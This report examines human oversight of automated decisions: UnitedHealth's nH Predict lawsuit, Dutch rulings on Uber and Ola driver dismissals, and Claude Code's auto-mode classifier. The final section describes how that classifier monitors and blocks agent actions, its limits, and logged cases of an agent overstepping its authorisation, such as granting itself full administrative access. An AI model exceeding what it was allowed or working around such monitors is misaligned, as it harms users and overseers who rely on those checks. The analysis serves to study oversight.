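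An appeal often supplies records that the first reviewer did not have, so a reversal does not prove that the reviewer was careless. Connole reports an objection from AHIP, the insurers' association, that the inspectors had ignored wide variation in the cost and quality of post-hospital care. The figures also don't show what nH Predict did. UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the program for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the month the inspectors studied. LeadingAge, an association of care providers, says in *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* that naviHealth uses an algorithm to determine both admission and length of stay.

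### Where the lawsuit stands

The family of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who had broken his leg and ankle, was among those who filed the suit in November 2023. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of his rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. UnitedHealth accepts that he appealed and that it did not pay for the services after the denial, but denies the plaintiffs' account of why.

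In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so a court can decide whether the company kept that promise without ruling on anyone's medical needs.

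| Question | Plaintiffs allege | UnitedHealth answers | Court so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who ended cover? | The program, in place of doctors | Only physicians, without relying on the program | Undecided |
| Did staff have to follow the estimate? | Yes, within 1%, or face discipline | Coordinators use clinical judgement | Undecided, but the company must disclose how it evaluated them |
| What was the program for? | Replacing medical judgement | Planning care and discharge | Undecided, but the company must disclose design documents |
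| How often was it wrong? | 90% of the time | Denies the allegation | No finding |

The disclosures follow from the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), which the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota issued on 9 March. The company had resisted handing over coordinators' performance measures, arguing that coordinators cannot deny care. It had agreed to show that medical directors' pay did not depend on how many requests they denied. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered disclosure for both groups, going back to November 2017. She also required documents about the company's internal AI Review Board and the savings the company expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth. The company may withhold the program's data, rules, source code and medical guidelines.

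Elkins cited a Senate investigation as one reason for looking at earlier years. The investigation found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance arm, denied 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022, according to the American Academy of Audiology's *AI and Algorithms Behind Surge in Medicare Advantage Care Denials*. Both figures date from after naviHealth began working for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. The denial rate rose steeply while the company was automating more of the process, but the figures can't isolate the effect of nH Predict.

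The court has not yet decided whether the case can proceed as a class action on behalf of other members. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, set 31 December 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs to request this and December 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. On 1 September she extended one of the earlier deadlines and asked both sides to propose new dates for others. Over the objection in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), she also let UnitedHealth amend its answer to add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits courts' power to revise prices filed with a regulator. The plaintiffs want compensation for premiums that they say paid for a human review they never received. UnitedHealth says that one plaintiff, Glennette Kell, had a plan with no premium.

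Other insurers face similar suits. *Plaintiffs' First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) accuses Humana, a large insurer, of using nH Predict in place of doctors. A separate case concerns a different tool, PxDx, which doctors at the insurer Cigna allegedly used to deny claims in batches at about one a second. Its plaintiffs asked on 30 October 2026 to represent a class of 3 million people, according to *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026).

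### When a shortened stay becomes a normal one

When an insurer uses a program that learns from the length of past stays, its payment decisions also affect the stays the program will learn from next. Suppose half of a group of patients need 14 days and the other half need 26. If the program cannot tell the two halves apart, it estimates the average, 20 days, for everyone. If the insurer stops paying on day 20 and patients then leave, the new records show stays of 14 and 20 days, an average of 17. The program learns from those records and estimates 17 days. If the insurer keeps ending payment at the estimated day, the next estimate is 15.5, and later ones keep falling towards 14, even though nobody has decided that patients need less care.

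The size of the effect depends on how many long stays the insurer cuts short. If m is the current estimate and q is the share of longer-stay patients who leave when it runs out, the next estimate is

½ × 14 + ½ × [(1 − q) × 26 + q × m]

If a fifth of them leave early, the estimate settles at about 19.3 days, close to 20. If four-fifths do, it settles at 16. Successful appeals reduce q, and a coordinator's target could raise it.

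The program's developers could reduce the problem by recording why each stay ended. A stay that ended because payment stopped on day 20 would then count as at least 20 days. Statisticians have standard methods for such data, but these usually assume that the interrupted stays would otherwise have resembled the rest. Insurers do not choose at random whose payments to stop, so a correction would also need information about patients' condition at that point. The developers would also have to decide how to count patients who stayed and paid for themselves. Lokken's stay would be recorded as about 19 days if the database counted only insured days, and as nearly a year if it counted all days in the facility.

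Patients in traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, are a useful comparison because no private insurer reviews their stays. But the length of their stays doesn't depend only on need either. Traditional Medicare pays in full for the first 20 days and then charges patients a daily amount, so some leave on day 20 for financial reasons. Others may stay too long because the facility earns money from each extra day. A stay that is shorter than past stays is therefore not necessarily too short.

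There is no public evidence that this feedback affected nH Predict. Demonstrating an effect would require successive versions of the model, the reason each stay in its data ended, and a comparison with patients whose insurer did not intervene. The March order lets UnitedHealth withhold the data and the code, but the design documents it must hand over could still show whether the developers considered the problem.

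### Laws that require a clinician to deny care

Before the Lokken family sued, federal rules already required a physician or another suitably qualified professional to review a Medicare Advantage denial made on medical grounds. In February 2024, the agency that runs Medicare added in guidance that an insurer may use software to predict the length of a stay but may not end payment based on that prediction alone.

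California went further with Senate Bill 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Only a licensed physician or another professional competent in the clinical question may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances and may not base its determination solely on group data. Insurers must also review the software's performance periodically. They may still approve care automatically, so the law requires a human decision only when the outcome goes against the patient.

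Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed related laws in 2025. Nebraska prohibits insurers from using artificial intelligence as the sole basis for a denial, while Texas prohibits an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly". A program that only suggests when to review a patient would easily comply with Nebraska's law, but a patient in Texas could argue that choosing when to review them was part of the decision.

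These state laws might not have protected the patients in the Minnesota case, because the Medicare Act displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage plans. The law firm AGG, in *UnitedHealthcare Must Face State Law Claims in Class Action Suit*, reads the 2025 ruling as leaving room for state claims that do not address the same subject as federal standards. A state law about who may deny care addresses nearly the same subject as those standards.

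### WISeR and contractors who share the savings

Traditional Medicare has seldom required approval before treatment. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that it made fewer than 400,000 such reviews in 2023, compared with nearly 50 million in Medicare Advantage. In January 2026, Medicare began a six-year trial of the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies use software to review requests for selected services that Medicare considers prone to waste, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. The trial does not cover nursing stays. Any recommendation not to pay must come from a licensed clinician, and providers can resubmit refused requests.

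Medicare pays these contractors a percentage of the spending their reviews avert, adjusted for performance. This discourages them from approving everything, but it also rewards wrongful refusals that nobody contests. Suppose a contractor earns $1,000 for each refusal that stands, and providers successfully challenge 18% of wrongful refusals, about the share of nursing admission denials that were appealed. The contractor then expects to earn $820 from each wrongful refusal. To remove that gain, Medicare would have to charge it about $4,560 for each wrongful refusal overturned. If providers successfully challenged half of wrongful refusals, a $1,000 charge would be enough.

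The clinician who signs the refusal therefore works for a company that gains from it, even if her own salary does not depend on it. Medicare can reduce the incentive by auditing refusals at random, which would find errors without relying on complaints from patients or providers.

### Whether a signature changes the result

Requiring a clinician's signature helps only if the clinician sometimes disagrees with the recommendation. The most useful figure would be the share of referred cases in which medical directors extend cover. If naviHealth's coordinators refer 100 patients and the directors extend cover for 40, the review clearly matters. If they extend it for only one, the low override rate may mean that the referrals were sound or that the directors approved denials with little scrutiny. Reviewing a random sample again, without the coordinator's notes or the program's estimate, would show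 which explanation is right.

The available evidence is indirect. If UnitedHealth's account is correct, physicians issued the nursing-facility denials that inspectors studied in 2024, and coordinators had already stopped using nH Predict for those requests. Yet insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that were appealed. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7% of its appealed denials, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. Physician sign-off had not prevented many denials that insurers reversed on appeal.

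Removing the software would not necessarily help either. The same article reports that naviHealth denied 73% of requests for long-term acute care hospitals and 68% for inpatient rehabilitation, where UnitedHealth says it does not use nH Predict. Many of those denials may have been right. Across all the insurers, patients won only 36% of appeals over long-term acute care, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*. But the figures suggest that a company's policies and incentives can produce high denial rates without nH Predict.

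Requiring a signature also makes each denial more expensive, which matters more for cheap care than for costly care. Suppose a proper review takes ten minutes of a doctor's time and costs $30. Refusing a $40 blood test would then save the insurer only $10, so it may simply pay. If ending a nursing stay five days early saves $2,500, the review costs just over 1% of that saving. The rule can therefore discourage mass refusals of small claims while barely changing the insurer's incentive to shorten nursing stays.

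### Blame, and the case for human review

Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when a complex system fails, the nearest person may take the blame for behaviour they could hardly control. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and its owner. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused on the operators more than on the systems that had confused them.

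The Minnesota case fits this argument only in part. The plaintiffs are suing the companies and have not blamed individual doctors. Unlike the people in Elish's examples, the coordinators would allegedly be punished for departing from the prediction, not for its mistakes. The financial loss fell mainly on patients, whose families paid around $220,000 in total, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

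The medical directors' signatures could still protect the company, even if nobody ever blames the doctors who signed. If the court finds that a doctor really made each decision, the claim that software replaced doctors fails. The patients would then have to challenge the medical judgement itself through Medicare's appeals procedure.

Elish's argument can also excuse people too easily. A physician who signs a denial has a professional duty to examine the case and the formal authority to refuse to sign, and she can object if she has no time to review the case. If she signs without reading, she deserves some of the blame. How much depends on the time, information and freedom the company gave her, which the disputed performance records might show.

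In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people generally cannot provide the oversight the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice and override good advice. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to front-line staff. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review and approve that justification before the system goes into use.

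The nH Predict dispute supports part of Green's argument. Federal rules already required professional review, and UnitedHealth defends its procedure by citing the physicians involved. The state laws that followed mostly require more of the same kind of review. Green wrote about government agencies, so his proposal applies most directly to WISeR. Medicare could publish how often contractors' clinicians reject the software's recommendation and how often an independent reviewer agrees with them.

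The lawsuit is also the best reply to Green. Claims survived only because UnitedHealth had promised that people would make the decisions, and those claims led the court to order the company to disclose how it designed and supervised the program. If the plan documents had said that software might decide, the patients would have had no such promise to enforce. A requirement for human review can therefore give patients grounds to sue a company even when the review catches few mistakes.

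California's law also combines a signature requirement with demands on the software, restricting decisions based on group data and requiring periodic performance checks. Green could answer that an insurer checking its own program will rarely find fault with it. The federal inspectors recommended that Medicare regularly collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved, which would let outsiders see where denials and reversals are concentrated. They also recommended correcting faulty first reviews and finding out why denial rates differ so much between companies, but the agency did not explicitly accept or reject those recommendations.

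## Uber and Ola: drivers dismissed by automated systems

UnitedHealth's defence depends on the doctors who signed its denials, and the Minnesota court has yet to decide whether they really made those decisions. Dutch judges have ruled on a similar question about Uber, the ride-hailing company. Uber closed the accounts of drivers its software had flagged for suspected fraud, and said that two employees had confirmed each case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the software alone had decided three of the four cases before it. On the same day it ruled on requests for data by drivers for Ola, an Indian company with a similar service.

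### What the systems detected and how they learned

Uber's fraud program, ERAF, checked drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules, according to *Uber judgment*, an account of the dismissal case by the law firm BDK Advokati. The signs of fraud in the disputed cases included irregular trips and software that manipulates the driver app, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber also closed accounts over low customer ratings. Ola gave each driver a fraud probability score and an earnings profile, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the Ola judgment.

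Uber and Ola resisted explaining the logic of these systems, so outsiders know little about whether they used outcome learning. A rule-based program need not learn, because people can write and change the rules themselves. They might change the rules after counting how many flagged drivers turned out to be cheating, but that count can be misleading. If a rule flags 200 drivers and reviewers confirm 190 as fraudsters, the rule seems 95% accurate, even if the reviewers would have confirmed almost anyone. A dismissed driver makes no more trips that could prove the reviewers wrong, which is another case of selective labels.

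Ratings are a clearer example of an outcome, since passengers can add a new one after every trip, but they also vary by chance. Suppose a company closes accounts that fall below 4.4 stars, and a driver's true average is 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.9 for individual ratings. At any one check, the driver has about a 13% chance of being below the limit if the company averages the last 100 ratings, and less than a 1% chance if it averages the last 500. The company chooses both the limit and the number of ratings, while passengers who give four stars may not know that their rating could contribute to a driver's dismissal.

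The Dutch foundation WIE International alleges that other Uber systems do learn from drivers' data. Its *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, the summary of a summons in a class action begun in 2026, claims that Uber used this data without a legal basis to train self-learning algorithms. The resulting system allegedly assigns each trip to a driver and sets the pay, with no human involvement.

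### From the first claims to the appeal

Drivers in London, supported by the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), began the litigation by requesting their personal data, as DutchNews.nl (2020) reported that July. They sued in Amsterdam because both companies controlled drivers' data from the Netherlands, according to ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory against Uber and Ola*. In October 2020, three British drivers and one Portuguese driver challenged their dismissals. The Next Web (2020) quoted Uber's reply that it had closed their accounts only after "manual reviews by our specialist team". The union claimed that Uber had wrongly accused more than 1,000 drivers since 2018, according to Ropes & Gray's *Uber challenged over alleged use of automated decision making*.

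In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's account of its reviews. Uber said it closed an account only if two members of its risk team agreed, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* entry. The court also held that Uber's system for matching drivers with passengers did not affect drivers enough to count as an automated decision, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. But it found that Ola's deductions from drivers' earnings were automated decisions.

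In April 2021, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate six other drivers within a week. This was a default judgment, which a court can give when the defendant does not respond, so the court did not test Uber's evidence about its reviewers. Uber's fraud flag had also led to one of the six losing the London taxi licence they needed to drive for other companies, because Uber routinely told the city's transport regulator about dismissals. A magistrates' court ordered the regulator to restore the licence, according to ADCU's *Dutch & UK courts order Uber to reinstate ‘robo-fired’ drivers*.

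### Why the review did not persuade the court

The four drivers who appealed had received messages saying that Uber had closed their accounts for fraud and that the decision was final. Only the message to the driver whom BDK Advokati calls plaintiff 3 described what the driver had done. Uber told the Court of Appeal that its ERAF software was just the first step, that two members of its operational risk team then made the decision, and that internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's findings for facts that would confirm or rule out fraud.

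The court was not persuaded, because Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the result. It saw no evidence that anyone had contacted plaintiffs 1, 2 and 4 or let them give their side. According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* entry on the dismissals, the risk team worked in Kraków, and Uber gave no examples or numbers of drivers the team had contacted between a temporary block and a final decision. The judges concluded that the review was "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation quoted by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers.

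The court reached the opposite conclusion for plaintiff 3. Uber had interviewed this driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a person had really intervened. Uber used the same protocols, software and team for all four drivers, but the court treated three of the decisions as automated and the fourth as human.

The judgment addressed how Uber decided to dismiss the drivers and did not settle whether they had cheated. Uber's reviewers may have studied each case carefully, but Uber had to show this with evidence about those cases. A written protocol was not enough, because it describes only what employees should do.

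### Five tests of a real review

EU guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, the rule on solely automated decisions, says that a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023), by Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, discusses how the court used this standard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, gives a more detailed account in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). For oversight to be effective, it says, operators need a means of overriding the system, the relevant information, the freedom to use their judgement, and intentions that suit the role. It also asks organisations to provide enough time and training. The EDPS does not present this as an interpretation of the law, so a court need not follow it, but the judgments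 and the paper together suggest five tests.

Uber's reviewers had formal authority to change the result, since both had to agree before Uber closed an account. But reviewers are not always free to use such authority. The EDPS describes a Polish employment service whose advisers could override the software that sorted job seekers, although some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Uber could have shown that its reviewers used their authority by telling the court how many flagged drivers they had cleared.

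Uber did not make the reviewers' qualifications clear to the court, according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. A reviewer judging whether a London trip was irregular has to know, for example, that a closed bridge can double the distance. The EDPS recommends training operators on cases where the system was wrong, since people who have seen such failures are less prone to automation bias.

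Neither BDK Advokati nor WageIndicator mentions how long the Kraków team spent on each case. The EDPS cites Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients automated debt notices. Many employees processed the notices without proper review because management targets rewarded volume. If a driver's case includes 30 suspicious trips and each takes a minute to read, a reviewer needs half an hour. A target of six cases an hour would give her time to read only ten of the trips.

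Uber's protocols required reviewers to consider more than the software's findings. But trip records show only that a driver took a detour, not why, so a reviewer who never asks the driver has little basis for disagreeing with the software. This may be why interviewing the driver mattered so much to the court.

**Independence.** Two reviewers protect a driver better than one only if they don't make the same mistakes. Suppose each wrongly confirms a false accusation with probability q, and let ρ measure how closely their mistakes coincide, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The chance that both confirm it is

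q² + ρq(1 − q)

If each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a wrongful dismissal (q), two independent reviewers both miss it in 4% of cases. They both miss it in 12% of cases if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.5, and in 20% if the second always copies the first. Among 300 innocent drivers, that means 12, 36 or 60 wrongful dismissals. The EDPS therefore distinguishes sequential checks, in which one person reviews another's decision, from parallel checks, in which neither knows the other's conclusion. Uber's unanimity rule could refer to either.

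It is harder to make reviewers independent of their employer. The EDPS cites an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not, and they tended to put the company's interests before fairness. A company cannot fix this by telling reviewers to be fair if it also judges them by the number of fraud cases they close.

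An outside audit of VioGén, a Spanish program that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. That rate alone is not enough to tell whether officers were checking the recommendations. Airports test security screeners more directly, with a system that inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to see whether they notice. Uber could similarly mix past cases in which a flagged driver proved innocent into its reviewers' work. If the reviewers cleared 45 of 50, Uber would have evidence that they could recognise the software's mistakes.

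### How a real review can cost a driver an explanation

The GDPR also gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Appeal held that companies must disclose the factors a system considered and their weight at an aggregate level, with an explanation complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for the decision. The court largely granted requests for information about how Uber matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and about the companies' fraud scores. Uber and Ola objected that this would expose trade secrets, but the court said they could protect those without withholding everything.

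However, the court limited this right to decisions that software makes alone. A company that adds a real reviewer does not have to explain the software under this provision, even if the reviewer relies heavily on it. Suppose an employee interviews a driver for ten minutes, finds the answers unconvincing and closes the account mainly because of a high fraud score. Because a person made the decision, the driver may never learn what raised the score.

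Metikoš criticises this reading. The wording of the GDPR is ambiguous, and in 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated. He prefers the Austrian view because software can play a crucial part in decisions that people formally make. In the SCHUFA case, the European Court of Justice treated a score on which others strongly rely as a decision in itself. Uber's case differs because Uber both calculated the score and closed the account, but it is just as unclear who decided when a reviewer almost always follows a score.

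### Penalties and fines

In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber still had not given the drivers a satisfactory explanation after the appeal. Uber had described only the human review, which the Court of Appeal had already dismissed as symbolic, and had said nothing useful about the software. It owed €4,000 for each day of delay, and the total had reached €584,000, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The judge refused to cap the penalty and wrote that Uber might be withholding information deliberately to protect its business model. At that rate, a year of delay would cost €1.46 million, which a company of Uber's size might prefer to pay rather than comply.

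The Dutch data protection authority imposed much larger fines on Uber: €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, €290 million in July 2024 for transferring personal data outside the EU, and €824,990,000 in August 2026 for closing drivers' accounts automatically. The 2026 case began in 2020 with a French complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), an announcement by the French authority CNIL, the regulators found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud or in temporary and permanent removals for low ratings. The Dutch authority examined conduct between 2018 and 2022, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*.

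Uber said it would appeal, called the fine disproportionate and denied having permanently removed drivers by computer. It said that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that its policies included human review, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands Data Protection Authority fines Uber EUR825m over automated suspensions*. Uber said 126 drivers across Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The regulator has not published a total for all the suspensions, so it is hard to judge whether the fine is proportionate. If Uber's figure is right, one employee could have spent an hour reviewing each of those 126 removals in about three weeks.

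### What the newer laws require

Under Article 22, a company can lawfully dismiss someone either by involving a person in the decision, or by automating the decision under one of the exceptions and offering safeguards such as a human review afterwards.

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, has the most specific rules. A person must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for a review within two weeks. The people who oversee its automated systems must have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. The rules also cover self-employed people, which matters to drivers in the Netherlands, where the Amsterdam Court of Appeal declined in January 2026 to treat all Uber drivers as employees,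 according to Eurofound's *Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers* (2026).

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the directive, which also requires a presumption of employment that platforms can rebut, as Linklaters' *The EU Platform Work Directive* notes. A directive binds governments, so a driver can generally rely on these rules against Uber only through national law. A driver in a country that missed the deadline still depends mainly on the GDPR.

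Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that employers use to decide on dismissals, to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and override or stop them. The Act also requires employers to assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them for employment systems to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act may not cover a program like ERAF if people wrote all its rules, because the Act's definition of AI excludes such software.

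Metikoš complained in 2023 that the draft AI Act gave affected people no right to an explanation. The final Act gives them that right for certain significant decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even when a person took part in the decision. This partly fills the gap that the Amsterdam court left.

The UK, by contrast, has loosened its rules. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies automate most significant decisions without relying on Article 22's narrow exceptions, provided they tell people about the decision and let them respond, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. These duties don't apply if a decision has "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can specify by regulation what that means. ADCU had objected to similar proposals in an earlier bill, which lapsed before the 2024 election.

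California's law of 30 September 2026 addresses dismissals that AI alone decides. As with Article 22, its effect depends on how much a person must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone. If clicking to approve the software's decision is enough, employers can comply without changing any outcomes.

| Law | Decisions covered | Role of a person |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Significant decisions that software makes alone | Takes part in the decision, or reviews it afterwards if an exception applies |
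| Platform Work Directive | Suspending, restricting or closing a platform worker's account | Makes the decision, and reviews it if the worker asks |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Uses of high-risk AI, including dismissal | Monitors the system and can override or stop it |
| UK Act of 2025 | Significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | Intervenes afterwards if the person asks |
| California's 2026 law | Dismissals that AI alone decides | Must take part for a dismissal to fall outside the law |

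Whether a review comes before or after a suspension matters most to drivers who live on each week's fares. Suppose a wrongly flagged driver earns €150 a day and a review takes ten days. A driver suspended before the review loses €1,500 and may not get it back, while one who keeps working until the review is finished loses nothing.

### Employers' objections

Employers' strongest argument for automatic suspension is speed. A fraudster who keeps access until an employee reads the file can go on cheating in the meantime, possibly overnight or across several accounts. Suppose a flagged account costs the company €200 a day if the driver is cheating, and suspension costs an innocent driver €150 a day. If p is the chance of fraud, suspending the account prevents more harm than it causes when

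200p > 150(1 − p)

or when p is above about 43%. An immediate suspension is therefore reasonable on strong evidence, even if some innocent drivers suffer. But a company that counts only its own losses will suspend accounts at a much lower p. With a 10% chance of fraud, suspension saves it €20 a day on average and costs drivers €135. Paying drivers for wrongful suspensions would make the company count both figures, and would also give it a reason to review cases quickly.

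Uber argued that disclosing its fraud detection methods would help people evade them and benefit competitors. This is a good reason to keep some details secret. If drivers knew that a rule flags five cancelled trips in an hour, a cheat could stop at four. Under the court's standard, a company can say that cancellations counted heavily against a driver without publishing the exact limit. It can also tell a driver which trips looked suspicious, since someone accused of inventing a trip needs to know which one.

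Cost is a weaker objection to human review of dismissals than of routine decisions, because a wrongful dismissal is among the most expensive errors a company can make about a worker. But the worker bears most of that loss, so the company may count only the reviewer's wages. Additional review also lets some fraudsters stay. If two independent reviewers each recognise 90% of real fraudsters and both must agree, the company removes only 81% of them. Uber's best-known warning about costs was that treating gig workers as employees could eliminate as many jobs as Volkswagen going out of business (Prakash, *Uber warns job losses would be ‘equivalent to VW going out of business’*, 2023).

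### What drivers have gained, and local managers have lost

Access to data lets drivers check an accusation against their own records. A driver who knows that Uber objected to three trips on a particular evening can look for messages from passengers or a notice of a road closure. The District Court's 2021 order also required Uber to reveal the ratings for individual trips without identifying passengers. Without these details, a driver can only deny the accusation in general terms, which gives a reviewer no reason to reopen the case.

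Drivers can also combine their data to study a system that none of them could understand alone. WIE International's claim uses trip records obtained through access requests. Oxera, an economics consultancy it hired, made a preliminary estimate that 48% of the drivers in its Dutch data earned less per hour because of Uber's automated system, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, it estimated that 66.7% of drivers were worse off, by an average of £5,337. These estimates come from one side of a lawsuit, and drivers who request their data may differ from those who don't. But they cover the system's effects on thousands of people, which an appeal against a single dismissal cannot do.

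The right to an explanation has been slower to help drivers. The four drivers filed their claims in October 2020, and three years later the District Court fined Uber for failing to explain two of the dismissals. Dismissed drivers usually need another job long before then.

Local managers have lost most of their influence over such decisions. At a small taxi firm, the manager who dismisses a driver has usually met them, may know the roads, and can hear their explanation the same day. That manager can also be biased or protect a friend, and a central team with written rules should treat drivers more consistently. Uber moved the decision to software and reviewers in Kraków, with no evident role for the staff nearest the driver. The people who chose ERAF's rules gained much of the authority that a local manager would have had.

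Responsibility has stayed with the company so far. In the Dutch cases, the court and the regulator penalised Uber, not the reviewers. The EDPS warns organisations not to use human overseers as scapegoats, a problem Elish called the moral crumple zone. The Platform Work Directive gives drivers a contact person with whom they can discuss the facts and reasons behind a decision. This person must have the competence, training and authority for the role, but the directive does not require them to work in the driver's city or country.

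## Claude Code: replacing permission prompts with an automatic check

Uber told a court that employees reviewed its software's accusations, but it could not show that the employees had influenced the result. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has tried to measure what human reviewers contribute in one of its own products. Claude Code is an agent that writes and runs software on a programmer's computer. It used to ask the programmer before each risky action, and programmers nearly always said yes. During 2026 Anthropic gave most of these decisions to a classifier, a second AI model that allows or blocks each action.

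### From a prompt for every command to a default without prompts

Suppose a programmer asks Claude Code to fix the checkout page of an online shop. The agent reads the code, changes some files, runs tests and perhaps copies the result to a shared server. Under the original default, Claude Code asked for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's March 2026 launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The programmer therefore could not start a long task and walk away.

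Many users had already turned off some or all permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped prompts altogether. Unattended runs at the 99.9th percentile also grew before auto mode existed, from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, while the median stayed at about 45 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

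Auto mode began as a research preview for customers on the Team plan. On 14 August Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. On 22 October it announced that most other Claude apps on those plans would follow the next week. Enterprise customers had to opt in at first, and Anthropic promised to email their administrators before changing the default. A new user on Pro, Max or Team who leaves the settings alone is therefore now "on the loop", able to monitor and intervene but no longer asked to approve actions before they run.

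### What the classifier checks

According to Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude can read and search files, and edit files inside the project it is working on, without the classifier's review. Project edits are exempt because programmers normally keep earlier versions and can undo them. The classifier checks the rest, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

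The check works in two stages. A quick filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a yes-or-no answer. If it flags an action, the classifier reviews the same evidence again, reasoning step by step, and may clear the action. Both stages use only the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic leaves out Claude's own explanations so that the decision depends on what the agent did, not on how well it justified it.

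The classifier's decision depends largely on whether the user authorised the action. A request to "clean up old branches" (parallel copies of the code) does not authorise Claude to delete branches that colleagues share on a server. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked for read-only access to billing records, and the classifier blocked Claude from creating a role with full administrative control of the account. More than twenty default rules also cover actions such as sending internal data outside the company, disabling logs and skipping safeguards on shared systems.

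When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If the agent is running as a background job with nobody to ask, it stops instead.

In fraud screening, a payment system sends doubtful cases to an analyst, whereas auto mode sends a blocked action back to the agent. A person sees it only if Claude asks or the session reaches one of the limits. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an alternative that Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had begun building. His prototype approved the routine 90% of actions and sent anything sensitive to a person. He dropped it when Anthropic released auto mode.

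The limits on blocks also depend on the classifier's judgement. In Anthropic's tests it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, so at that rate twenty false alarms would take about 5,000 checked actions. A session that reaches the limit has therefore probably included actions that were rightly blocked. But the limits do not count dangerous actions that the classifier allows, so they give the user no warning of them.

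### Updates from logged incidents

Anthropic updates the classifier by releasing new versions, rather than having it learn from each session as it happens. It writes the classifier's instructions as a fixed template, keeps an internal log of incidents in which an agent overstepped, and tests the classifier on past and simulated actions before each release. In this respect the classifier resembles the locked models that hospitals use, although a software company can replace its version far more often. One recent update gave the classifier information about unsaved work that a command could destroy. Another made it check whether a file transfer's destination was public or private.

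The earlier engineering post reports how the two stages performed on three test sets.

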